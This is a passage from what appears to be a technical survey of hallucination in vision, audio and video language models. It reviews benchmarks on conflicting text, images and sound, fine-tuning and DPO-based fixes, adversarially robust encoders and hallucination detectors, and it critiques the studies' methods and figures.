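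| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 80.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 | 82.7 | 67.6 | 23.5 |

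Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which followed false text in most conflicts about photographs even though it could answer 79 percent of the questions from the photograph alone. It fits most of the other models less well because their preference varied widely by task. GPT-4o, for example, followed the text in 49 percent of conflicts about mathematics but less than 1 percent of those about web pages.

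Mathematics was also the task where the models read the images worst, with accuracies of 34 to 59 percent without extra text. Relying more on text is reasonable when the visual evidence is weak, and the models tended to follow whichever input, text or image, produced the more confident answer on its own.

The ratio can understate the harm because it leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the false text in only 29 percent of conflicts about photographs, yet its accuracy fell by 35 points. The false text apparently also led it to many wrong answers that the text did not suggest.

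In the web page task, models identified the brand on a page from a screenshot and the page's code. This matters for security because a phishing site can put another company's name in its code to avoid detection. Misleading code of this kind reduced Molmo's accuracy from 87.4 to 41.4 percent but did not reduce the accuracy of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet. All these models date from 2024, so the differences between tasks are now more informative than the accuracy levels.

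Telling the models which source to use had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8 percent when told to focus on the text and 14.2 percent when told to focus on the image. Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image.

Fine-tuning worked much better. Deng and colleagues used 1,000 examples, divided evenly among text-only tasks, ordinary image questions, and image questions with correct, false and irrelevant text. With false text, accuracy on photographs rose from 28.7 to 71.3 percent for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 50.8 to 82.7 percent for Qwen2-VL-7B. Without added text, accuracy fell by at most 2 points. With correct text, it fell by 5 to 6 points, so part of the change was that the models relied less on text in general, even when it was correct.

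The researchers suggest that the preference comes from an imbalance in the training data. Suppose a model trains on $N$ text-only examples and $M$ multimodal ones, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error from fitting both with one model. Their upper bound on the model's loss includes the term $\frac{M}{N+M}\varepsilon$ for text and $\frac{N}{N+M}\varepsilon$ for multimodal data. With nine text examples for every multimodal one, these terms are $0.1\varepsilon$ and $0.9\varepsilon$.

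This theory explains why a model might be worse at images than at text, but an upper bound on each loss doesn't determine which source the model follows when both appear in one prompt. The fine-tuning result also suggests a different cause, since 1,000 examples barely change the ratio of $N$ to $M$. A lack of training on contradictory text seems a better explanation. Ahmed and colleagues' work on missing images supports it, because their models learned to reject wrong images only after training on examples of them.

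### Names in the picture and pressure in the prompt

Text can lower accuracy even when it is true. In VLMBias, the test with the five-legged animals, Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name into the altered images, and accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. The name may make the usual count easier to recall. In CounterCount, however, leaving the subject's name out of the question made little difference.

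Forceful wording may also push models to invent details. To test this, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, generated 600 images in which one important detail was missing or unreadable, such as the name on a badge or the time on a clock. They then asked three small open models for the detail, using prompts with five levels of pressure. The mildest prompt for a badge was "Is the name clearly visible in this image?", and the strongest ordered the model to provide the name immediately "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

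Hallucination rose sharply from the first level to the second in all three models, but the rate fell at the third level in Qwen3-VL-8B, the fourth in Qwen2-VL-7B, and the fifth in MiniCPM-V 2.6. Hong and colleagues suggest that strong commands sometimes trigger the refusals that models learn in safety training.

The prompts differ in more than force, which makes the cause hard to identify. The first level is a yes-or-no question and the others are requests for a transcription, so the initial jump may come from the change of task. The fifth-level prompt for clocks is a request for "the name" on the clock, apparently by mistake.

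The scoring also counts any refusal as free of hallucination. In one published example, a model declined to give the name on an unreadable badge because that might compromise privacy, which implies that there was a name to read. The study is decent evidence that more pressure doesn't always lead to more invention, but it offers little evidence about whether the models became more honest.

### Separating language errors from visual ones

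*HallusionBench* (2023) was an early attempt to separate two sources of error: "language hallucination", in which a model reaches a conclusion without using the image, and "visual illusion", in which it confidently misreads the image. The test has about 1,129 questions on 165 original images and 181 hand-edited versions. If an edit changes the right answer and the model repeats its old one, it may be answering from memory. But a model that can't see the edit clearly would make the same mistake.

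The test is still difficult for small open models, which got only about half the questions right in the 2026 experiments by Chan and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues. Neither study shows how well the strongest commercial models now do.

### Hearing what is only visible

Sound adds more ways for one input to mislead a model about another. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,200 video, audio and combined clips, 200 for each of six kinds of error. Every clip has one question about something present and one about something absent. The first three kinds in the table test whether a model relies too heavily on one channel, and the last three test for false associations learned from training data.

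| Category | Example of the error |
|---|---|
| Visual dominance | A hammer is visible but silent, and the model reports hammering |
| Audio dominance | Thunder is audible, and the model reports lightning that the video does not show |
| Language dominance | Someone wears tiny shoes on their fingers, and the model reports shoes on feet |
| Visual–language association | The model sees a person and reports a phone |
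| Audio–language association | A dog whimpers, and the model reports barking |
| Visual–audio–language association | The model hears birds and reports trees |

Reporting a bark because a silent dog is visible would be visual dominance. For the false associations, many questions name something that often appears alongside the clip's actual content in training captions. If $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the sets of captions that mention two things, their co-occurrence score is

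$$\frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i| + |S_j|}.$$

If 1,000 captions mention birds, 3,000 mention trees and 400 mention both, the score is 0.1. In three open models, the pairs behind hallucinated answers had higher scores than the pairs behind correct ones.

The researchers tested which channel dominated by degrading one of them. As they blurred the video of the hammer, the model became less likely to report hammering. Adding noise to the thunder made it less likely to report lightning. Blurring the video of the finger shoes had the opposite effect, since the model then had less evidence against its expectation that people wear shoes on their feet.

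Each test covers one clip and doesn't cleanly separate dominance from false association. A visible hammer presumably suggests hammering because the two often occur together, so blurring the hammer would reduce the error under either explanation. The six categories are better seen as ways of choosing difficult questions than as separate causes.

The table shows how often, in percent, the six models that accept both video and sound correctly answered "no" when asked about something absent. The last column shows how often they correctly answered "yes" across all categories.

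| Model | Visual dominance | Audio dominance | Language dominance | Visual–language | Audio–language | All three | Correct "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.0 | 82.0 | 61.5 | 90.5 | 14.5 | 67.0 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.5 | 86.5 | 62.0 | 90.0 | 39.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Reka Core | 69.4 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 94.5 | 76.0 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 75.5 | 90.0 | 43.0 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 71.7 |
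| FAVOR | 21.5 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 69.0 | 92.2 |
| GroundingGPT | 1.0 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 36.5 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 96.6 |

All six models did worse on visual dominance than on audio dominance, so they were more likely to hallucinate sounds from the video than visual content from the audio. Leng and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger amount of visual training data.

A preference for one answer distorts these scores. GroundingGPT said "yes" to nearly everything. Reka Core scored far better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on audio–language associations, but it recognised only 25 percent of the sounds that were present, while Gemini recognised 94 percent. Averaging the two kinds of question gives 50.5 percent for Reka and 54.3 percent for Gemini, both close to guessing.

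The study also covers seven video-only and four audio-only models. GPT-4o scored highest on resisting language dominance, at 84 percent. Larger language models helped in this category; LLaVA-OneVision's score rose from 55.0 percent with 0.5 billion parameters to 75.5 percent with 72 billion. Size made little difference to scores on visual–language associations, which fits the idea that models learn these associations from their training captions.

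### Training a model to use sound and video

*AVHBench* (2024) tests whether sound leads a model to hallucinate something in the video, and whether video leads it to hallucinate a sound. It also includes tasks on matching sound to video and describing both.

In *OmniDPO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both tests to evaluate a training method meant to reduce text dominance. The method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the reference.

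To make a pair, the researchers had an audio model describe a clip's sound. A vision-language model then answered a question about the clip twice, with and without this description. In one example, the better answer is "A band is singing for a music video" and the worse one describes the band as posing silently. Two people checked each example, and the final set contains 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos.

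The method also compares the same good answer under clear and noisy input. Write $A$ for the clear sound and $A^-$ for the sound with noise added. Let $r(A)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the good answer, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives to it, and let $r(A^-)$ be the same ratio with the noisy sound. The video and the question stay the same. The loss for sound is

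$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aud}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(A)}{r(A^-)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the answer's probability with clear sound and halves it with noisy sound, the loss falls to 0.63. A matching loss does the same for video.

A model could satisfy the video loss by learning to be less confident whenever it detects noise, so Chen and colleagues claim too much when they argue that it can only do so by using the video. Each loss also lowers the probability of the whole answer under noisy input, including any parts that depend only on the other channel.

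The gains were largest for Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench, where accuracy rose from 74.1 to 84.4 percent when sound was the misleading channel and from 67.6 to 77.5 percent when video was. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gained only 2.2 and 3.9 points. Ordinary DPO lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.4 points in the first case and raised it by 1.1 in the second, so most of Qwen's improvement came from the loss terms for sound and video.

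Some of that improvement came from Qwen reporting objects less often. Calculated from the published precision and recall, its false reports of absent objects fell from 40 to 10 percent, but the share of real objects it missed rose from 11 to 21 percent.

On the test by Leng and colleagues, the improvement was smaller and uneven. Averaged over the six categories, Qwen's correct "no" answers rose from 70.8 to 74.7 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for ordinary DPO. On language dominance, the problem the method was meant to address, Qwen rose from 74.0 to 75.5 percent, slightly less than with ordinary DPO. MiniCPM improved more, from 72.0 to 82.0 percent, but its score for audio dominance fell from 34.5 to 32.5 percent.

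Training on only one channel could hurt performance on another. Training Qwen with only the video loss lowered its rate of correct "no" answers from 78.0 to 63.0 percent on audio–language associations and from 90.5 to 66.0 percent on associations among all three channels. The channel a model relies on most therefore depends at least partly on recent training and can change quickly.

### Whether one channel usually wins

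Two tests of the same model can give opposite results. On AVHBench, the original Qwen2.5-Omni reported 64 percent of the absent sounds that the video suggested, compared with 40 percent of the absent objects that the sound suggested. On the dominance questions by Leng and colleagues, it reported 44 percent of the absent sounds and 61 percent of the absent objects. A general preference for sight or sound can't explain both results, so the particular clips and questions must matter a great deal.

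Some models neglect sound when it conflicts with the video. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) paired videos with mismatched sound and asked models about one or the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT answered questions about the video almost as accurately as they had without the mismatch, but their accuracy on questions about the sound fell to between 1 and 4 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni became less accurate on both, which suggests that it mixed the two channels instead of ignoring one.

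In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models an image, a sound and a short sentence, each on a different, unrelated subject, and asked what the example was mainly about. Each of the three answer options matched one input. Eight of the ten models chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72 percent of cases and the text in 7 percent. The other two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text 52 percent of the time. No model chose the sound in more than about a fifth of cases.

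When Yan and colleagues gave the models only an image and a sentence, all ten answered from the image, including the two that had followed the text when an unrelated sound was also present. Those two models therefore do not rank their inputs in a fixed order. The question has no correct answer, so choosing the image here is a preference and not a hallucination.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the ten models tested rely disproportionately on text. The researchers started with text, image and sound that agreed, then replaced some of them with material on another subject. In seven models, sound had a negative Shapley value, meaning that adding it lowered performance on average across the possible combinations of inputs. The texts were narrative passages written by people, while Yan and colleagues used single sentences such as "the bird is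 squawking". Longer passages give a model more information, which may explain much of the disagreement.

The structure of the conflict seems to matter even more. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 3,300 tasks that require models to combine inputs or resolve contradictions between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models, scoring 73.2 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for people and 44.0 percent for Qwen3-Omni, the best open model. An earlier Gemini model helped write the tasks, which may have given Gemini models an advantage.

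In the hardest type of task, a video shows what caused an event while a voice confidently names a different cause. Ten models were right 5.5 percent of the time on average. In the easiest type, the sound also contradicts the video, but a remark such as "the ruler shown is illustrative only" indicates which evidence to discount, and a still image can settle the matter. There the average was 61.6 percent. (The paper elsewhere gives 33 and 92 percent for these two types, so the large gap is more reliable than the exact scores.)

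Mukherjee and colleagues attribute 86 to 95 percent of errors to models following one input and ignoring the others, but which input they followed depended on the type of task. They measured attention in four models and describe three as bypassing sound, because those three gave most of their attention to text. This description is hard to reconcile with the results on the hardest tasks, where ignoring the voice should have made the right cause easier to name. The text in these tasks is mainly the question itself, so attention to text is a poor indicator of which evidence a model used.

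When speech and written text conflict, models have more consistently favored the text. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) tested four models that answered 77 to 97 percent of questions correctly from speech alone. When written text contradicted the speech, they followed the written text far more often than they did when the speech was also given to the language model as text. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) also found that audio models strongly preferred text, whether the speech or the text came first, so input order cannot be the whole cause.

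*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* also tested where the preference for text arises. Training the audio projector on contradictory examples made the model follow text 26.5 percent more often, while training the language model reduced this by 23.9 percent. Together with the high scores on speech alone, this is good evidence that usable information about the speech reached the language model, which gave it too little weight. Conflicts with pictures may have a different cause, because visual encoders often miss the details that the text gets wrong.

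## Robust encoders and hallucination detectors tested on shifted inputs

If faulty encoding causes hallucination, a better encoder should reduce it without any change to the language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with eight different encoders on ordinary and attacked photographs. Seven of the encoders had undergone adversarial training, which is meant to make a network resist small harmful changes to its input.

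### Training on the worst small change

Adversarial training solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)} \left[ \max_{|\delta_k| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, p,\, y) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $p$ for the prompt, $y$ for the right answer and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. The inner step searches within the budget for the change $\delta$ to the image that increases the loss the most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

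Suppose one set of weights gives a loss of 0.2 on a photograph and 3.0 on its worst altered version, while another gives 0.4 and 0.7. Ordinary training favours the first set and adversarial training favours the second, so adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images by some amount.

FARE trains an existing CLIP encoder to give an altered photograph nearly the same vectors that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. Developers can put the new encoder into a finished vision-language model without retraining the rest, but Malik and colleagues argue that staying so close to CLIP limits how robust the encoder can become.

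The AdvXL encoders instead learned to match images with captions from the web through adversarial training. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G then had further adversarial training on ImageNet's object categories, but AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same size and design as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, did not.

The researchers also tried adversarial training on the vision-language model itself. During instruction tuning, they attacked each training image with a budget of 4/255 and trained the projector and language model on the perturbed images, leaving the encoder frozen.

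The table shows the main results. The caption score, CIDEr, measures overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The question score is the average percent accuracy on four tests. The attack had full access to each model and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column gives F1 for unaltered photographs on POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects.

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked | POPE |
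|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 | 86.4 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 | 77.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 | 82.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 | 83.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 84.8 |

The choice of encoder greatly affected performance under attack. After adversarial instruction tuning, the model with ordinary CLIP still scored near zero under attack, and its caption score on unaltered photographs fell from 100.3 to 54.8. Training the projector and language model evidently could not compensate for the damaged visual tokens.

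In a transfer test, an attack computed on the CLIP version with a perturbation budget of 4/255 reduced that model's MSCOCO caption score from 126.5 to 3.0. The same altered photographs did not lower the AdvXL-H version's score, which was 108.6 on them and 108.4 on the originals. Both versions used the same language model, so the attack depended on the encoder.

On ordinary photographs, however, the robust encoders did not reduce hallucination. CLIP had the highest POPE score of any single encoder, and FARE scored more than 9 points lower. Malik and colleagues' claim that robust training improves the model's grounding holds only in comparison with other robust encoders.

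This result counts against the simple idea that fragile encoding causes everyday hallucination. It doesn't rule out alignment error in general, because the robust encoders also seem to have lost detail. Accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, fell from 42.9 percent with CLIP to 39.0 with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0 with FARE and 22.6 with AdvXL-G. A fairer test would need an encoder that is more robust than CLIP and preserves as much detail.

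The POPE scores also don't show how often these models invent objects under attack. The caption scores suggest the robust versions do better, but CIDEr falls both when a caption invents objects and when it leaves them out.

Using two encoders did not combine their strengths. Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raised the POPE score from 82.4 to 86.3, about the same as CLIP alone, but lowered the MSCOCO caption score under a 4/255 attack from 93.2 to 18.1. The language model receives the output of both encoders, so an attacker only has to corrupt one.

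Training the robust encoder along with the rest of the model was also a mistake, lowering the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. The limited adversarial training at this stage apparently undid some of what the encoder had learned from far more data.

Larger robust encoders may lose less accuracy on ordinary images. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, matched CLIP's caption score on unaltered photographs (100.0) and scored 44.2 under attack. Even so, every model in the comparison lost more than half of its caption score under the strongest attack. A robust encoder also doesn't help when a caption is false or an image is missing. Those cases need a different remedy, such as training the model to decline to answer. Nor does a robust encoder teach the model to count the legs of a five-legged puma instead of assuming there are four.

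### Noise that improves answers

Adding random noise to an attacked photograph can undo part of the attack. When Malik and colleagues did this before the ordinary CLIP version of LLaVA processed the photographs, the cosine similarity between the visual tokens of the attacked photographs and those of the originals rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and the model's scores recovered to roughly the level of the robust models. The noise disrupts the precise combination of pixel values that the attack depends on but preserves the photograph's main content. This defence still worked when the attack allowed for random noise, but the researchers say it fails against an attacker who can adapt fully to it.

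Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison as Cure*, used optimised noise on ordinary photographs to make models hallucinate less. Their method doesn't need to know the right answer. It compares what the model writes under different conditions, using CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar two answers are, and looks for a change to the image that does three things:

- It makes the answer to the question more similar to what the model writes about the image when nobody asks a question.
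- It makes that answer less similar to what the model writes about a heavily degraded copy of the image.
- It makes the model's unprompted description of the image less similar to its description of the degraded copy.

The last two goals are meant to weaken the learned prior. A model's description of a badly degraded photograph must come largely from that prior, so moving the answer away from that description should bring it closer to the visible evidence.

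The method tries random changes to the image, measures how each one affects these goals and combines the results to estimate the best direction for an update. Each update used ten random changes and took about 23 runs of the model, which makes the method slow for everyday use.

They tested eight models on 9,000 POPE questions about 500 MSCOCO photographs. Accuracy improved for all eight, and InternVL2 gained the most, at 2.81 points. The gains were largest on the adversarial questions, where reducing the influence of the prior should help most because these questions ask about absent objects that would fit the scene. They chose the weights of the three goals and the strength of the degradation separately for each model, so a new model would need its own tuning.

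It is less surprising than it sounds that better answers lie so close to ordinary images. For a small change $\delta$, the loss on the right answer is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g \cdot \delta,$$

where $g$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If adding $\delta$ does harm, subtracting it should do about as much good. An ordinary photograph is just one point in this space, with slightly better and slightly worse versions on every side.

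Attacks still have far larger effects than the helpful noise. Models already answer most POPE questions correctly, which leaves less room for improvement than for damage. An attacker also usually knows which answer to push the model away from, while Zhang and colleagues had to rely on indirect signs.

A small change can also correct only errors that were close calls. If a model gives an absent fork a 52 percent chance of being there, a slight shift turns "yes" into "no", but the same shift changes nothing if the model gives the fork 95 percent. The method therefore shows that some hallucinations are close calls, but not whether the encoder or the prior pushed the model to the wrong answer.

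### Detectors that mostly measure word position

A detector might warn the user about errors that a repair can't prevent. Many detectors look for signs of hallucination inside the model while it generates text. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven of these, none of which required training. Each detector scored every object named in a caption, and CHAIR's labels identified which objects were absent from the photograph.

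The metric was AUROC, the chance that a hallucinated object gets a higher score than a correctly named one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The table shows averages over six models and 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. A "blind" detector, included for comparison, uses only the word's position in the caption.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 81.3 |
| PAS | Attention to earlier words of the caption | 81.2 |
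| Blind detector | Position of the word, as a share of caption length | 80.5 |
| GLSim | Similarity of the word's vector to those of the image patches and the end of the prompt | 79.5 |
| Internal Confidence | How well the image patches alone predict the word | 76.2 |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity of the word's vector to those of the image patches | 73.2 |
| Entropy | Uncertainty about which word comes next | 71.9 |
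| Negative log-likelihood | How improbable the chosen word was | 70.3 |

The blind detector scored within a point of the best methods without using the image or the meaning of the caption. Models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small or doubtful ones later, so hallucinated objects tend to appear late in the caption.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the other detectors also relied on position by deleting the sentences before an object in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions and recalculating the scores. As a control, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removed the content but kept the object in nearly the same position. Position alone accounted for about 98 percent of the drop in scores for PAS, 93 percent for SVAR, 67 percent for GLSim and 20 percent for Contextual Lens.

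They then replaced the photograph with a plain grey image but kept the original caption and labels. A detector that depends on the photograph should drop to chance. The two output-based detectors and Internal Confidence did, and GLSim and Contextual Lens came close. SVAR and PAS performed nearly as well as before, although SVAR is supposed to measure how much the model uses the image.

The clearest detector failure came from changing the prompt while keeping the same photographs. Asking LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first moved hallucinations to the start of the caption. SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance, while Internal Confidence, GLSim and Contextual Lens did better. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only objects that the model named under both prompts.

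Chen and colleagues also sorted hallucinations by whether the model would still produce the same word if a grey image replaced the photograph. If it would, the error probably came from language. All five internal detectors clearly beat the two that use only output probabilities on these errors, but had no consistent advantage on errors that depended on the photograph. The internal detectors are therefore least useful where alignment error is most likely, for example when an attack has made the encoder's output indicate an ambulance.

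A simple classifier trained on all seven scores and word position reached an AUROC of 89 percent for LLaVA-1.5-13B, up from 83 percent for position alone. That result is for ordinary captions, where position is informative. The classifier may have learned to rely on position as well, in which case it would also perform worse when the order of objects changes.

### Separating evidence from habit

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to use position in the caption without depending on it too much. The paper first examines whether models attend less to the image when they hallucinate. In 5,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinated objects received less attention than correct ones on average, but as much or more at most positions in the caption.

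This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data reverses within each group. Suppose correct objects get 10 units of attention early in a caption and 4 late, while hallucinated ones get 11 and 5. If 80 percent of correct objects but only 20 percent of hallucinated ones come early, correct objects average 8.8 units and hallucinated ones 6.2.

Repetition is a similar confounder. Models attend to the image more when they first mention an object, and they repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between correct and hallucinated objects nearly disappeared.

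These comparisons count against the idea that hallucinations occur because attention drifts from the image. Attention to the image declines as the caption gets longer, but at a given position it differs little between true and false words. The averages cover many layers and attention heads, though, so some heads may still carry a useful signal.

HaloProbe looks for such signals with two small networks. The first uses the attention of individual heads and the model's confidence, along with position and repetition. Its training data contain equal numbers of correct and hallucinated objects for each combination of position and repetition, so those two cues alone can't predict whether an object is correct. The second network uses only position and repetition, in their natural proportions, and learns how often an object with a given combination of the two is correct.

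If the first network gives a probability $f$ that the object is correct and the second gives $g$, Bayes' rule combines them as

$$p = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}.$$

With $f = 0.6$, an early object with $g = 0.9$ has a 93 percent chance of being correct, while a late one with $g = 0.4$ has a 50 percent chance.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe classified 90.0 percent of objects correctly, with an AUROC of 93.5 percent. The best earlier detector in the comparison had a reported accuracy of 84.5 percent on a different random sample. Calling every object correct would already give more than 84 percent accuracy, so both accuracies are less impressive than they look, and the AUROC is better evidence that HaloProbe has learned something useful.

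Zohrabi and colleagues also used HaloProbe to repair captions, marking suspect objects for GPT-5 to edit out. For Qwen3-VL, the share of captions naming an absent object fell from 24.8 to 12.2 percent, and F1 for the objects named stayed at 74.6. For LLaVA-1.5, the share fell from 51.6 to 17.6 percent. In another version, the model wrote five continuations at a time and HaloProbe picked the best. Unlike visual-entropy decoding, this method does not change the word probabilities. It reduced LLaVA-1.5's share from 52.0 to 25.2 percent.

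These gains depended heavily on the surface cues. Removing position and repetition raised the average share of LLaVA-1.5 captions naming an absent object from 19.4 to 36.1 percent across three repair settings. Keeping the cues but training a single network on the natural, unbalanced data raised it to 25.8 percent.

A different prompt, such as one asking for small objects first, would make the second network's estimates wrong. HaloProbe's design makes this easier to fix, since a developer could retrain the second network on new captions or set $g$ to 0.5 and rely on the first network. The main experiments used MSCOCO photographs and one standard prompt, so they don't show how well either fix would work.

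Detectors of this kind also miss every omission, because they score only the objects a caption names.

### Conflict and ignorance as warning signs

Huang and colleagues tested a hallucination detector on attacked and unusual images. It needs no training and only one run of the model. In the language model's last step, each number in an internal vector raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The detector separates the contributions for and against each token before they cancel out, whereas ordinary measures of uncertainty use the resulting probabilities.

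Suppose two numbers contribute +3 and −3 to a token's score, and in another case the contributions are +0.1 and −0.1. Both totals are zero, but the first case involves strong evidence on both sides, which the researchers call conflict, and the second involves hardly any evidence, which they call ignorance. With $o_j$ for the total opposing evidence against token $j$, their formula for ignorance is

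$$\text{ignorance} = \sum_j e^{-o_j}.$$

In the example, the token adds 0.05 to ignorance in the first case and 0.90 in the second. The formula leaves out supporting evidence, so a token with strong support and no opposition would add the maximum of 1, which doesn't fit the usual meaning of ignorance.

The table gives AUROC, in percent, for detecting wrong answers. The first three columns of figures are averages over four small models, and the last three are for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. "Best other" is the best of five existing methods for that kind of input.

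| Input | Best other | Conflict | Ignorance | Best other, 72B | Conflict, 72B | Ignorance, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination questions | 74.2 | 76.1 | 65.7 | 78.3 | 81.7 | 76.3 |
| Adversarial images | 71.7 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 82.3 | 75.9 | 66.5 |
| Out-of-distribution images | 69.4 | 89.4 | 94.8 | 71.7 | 73.1 | 71.4 |

For the small models, the detector seems to work better on shifted inputs than on ordinary hallucinations. Huang and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come from conflict, while failures on unusual images come from missing information.

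There is good reason to doubt this, because the right answer to every question was "yes". For adversarial images, the researchers asked whether the image showed its true category. For out-of-distribution images, which were corrupted or imitated an artistic style, they asked whether the true caption matched. A score that was always higher for "no" than for "yes" would therefore detect nearly every error without measuring uncertainty. This could explain why ignorance reached 99.9 percent for one model on both kinds of input. Adding questions with "no" as the right answer would show whether this is the reason.

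Another problem is that some labels may be wrong. An image generator made the out-of-distribution images from the captions, and generators sometimes leave out things the captions mention. A model that answered "no" to such an image may have been right.

On the 72-billion-parameter model, the detector's advantage on out-of-distribution images almost vanished, and an existing method did better on adversarial ones. Conflict was also a slightly better signal than ignorance on out-of-distribution images, contrary to the proposed explanation. The results for hallucination questions held up better and are the best evidence that conflict is a useful signal. The detector needs access to a model's internal vectors, so users of closed commercial models can't apply it. It also flags errors without correcting them.

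### Checking answers with other models

Checking a model with outside tools avoids relying on a faulty model to reveal its own faults. *ORCA* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2025) used a language model to question a vision-language model, an object detector and two other small vision models about the same image. If their answers disagreed, the language model asked follow-up questions. For example, if one model reported a person in a brown shirt, it asked the others what was wearing a brown shirt. It stopped when the answers agreed or after three rounds.

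On POPE's adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 51.0 to 90.3 percent for mPLUG-Owl, from 70.0 to 92.0 for MiniGPT-4 and from 85.7 to 92.3 for Qwen-VL-Chat. The three systems started far apart but ended up almost equally accurate, so the outside tools probably supplied most of the correct answers. These tools had an advantage on this test because the object detector, DETR, normally learns to find the same 80 kinds of MSCOCO object that POPE asks about.

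When Yu and colleagues attacked the POPE photographs, ORCA raised accuracy by an average of 20.11 points. This gain fits the transfer results for encoders, since a change that misleads one network often fails on a differently trained one. The attacks were designed to transfer between models but did not target ORCA's tools. An attacker who knew the tools could try to mislead all of them at once.

ORCA is also limited by what its tools can detect. An object detector can identify a dog in a picture but miss that it has five legs, and agreement between several models is weak evidence about the number of legs if they all learned that dogs have four.
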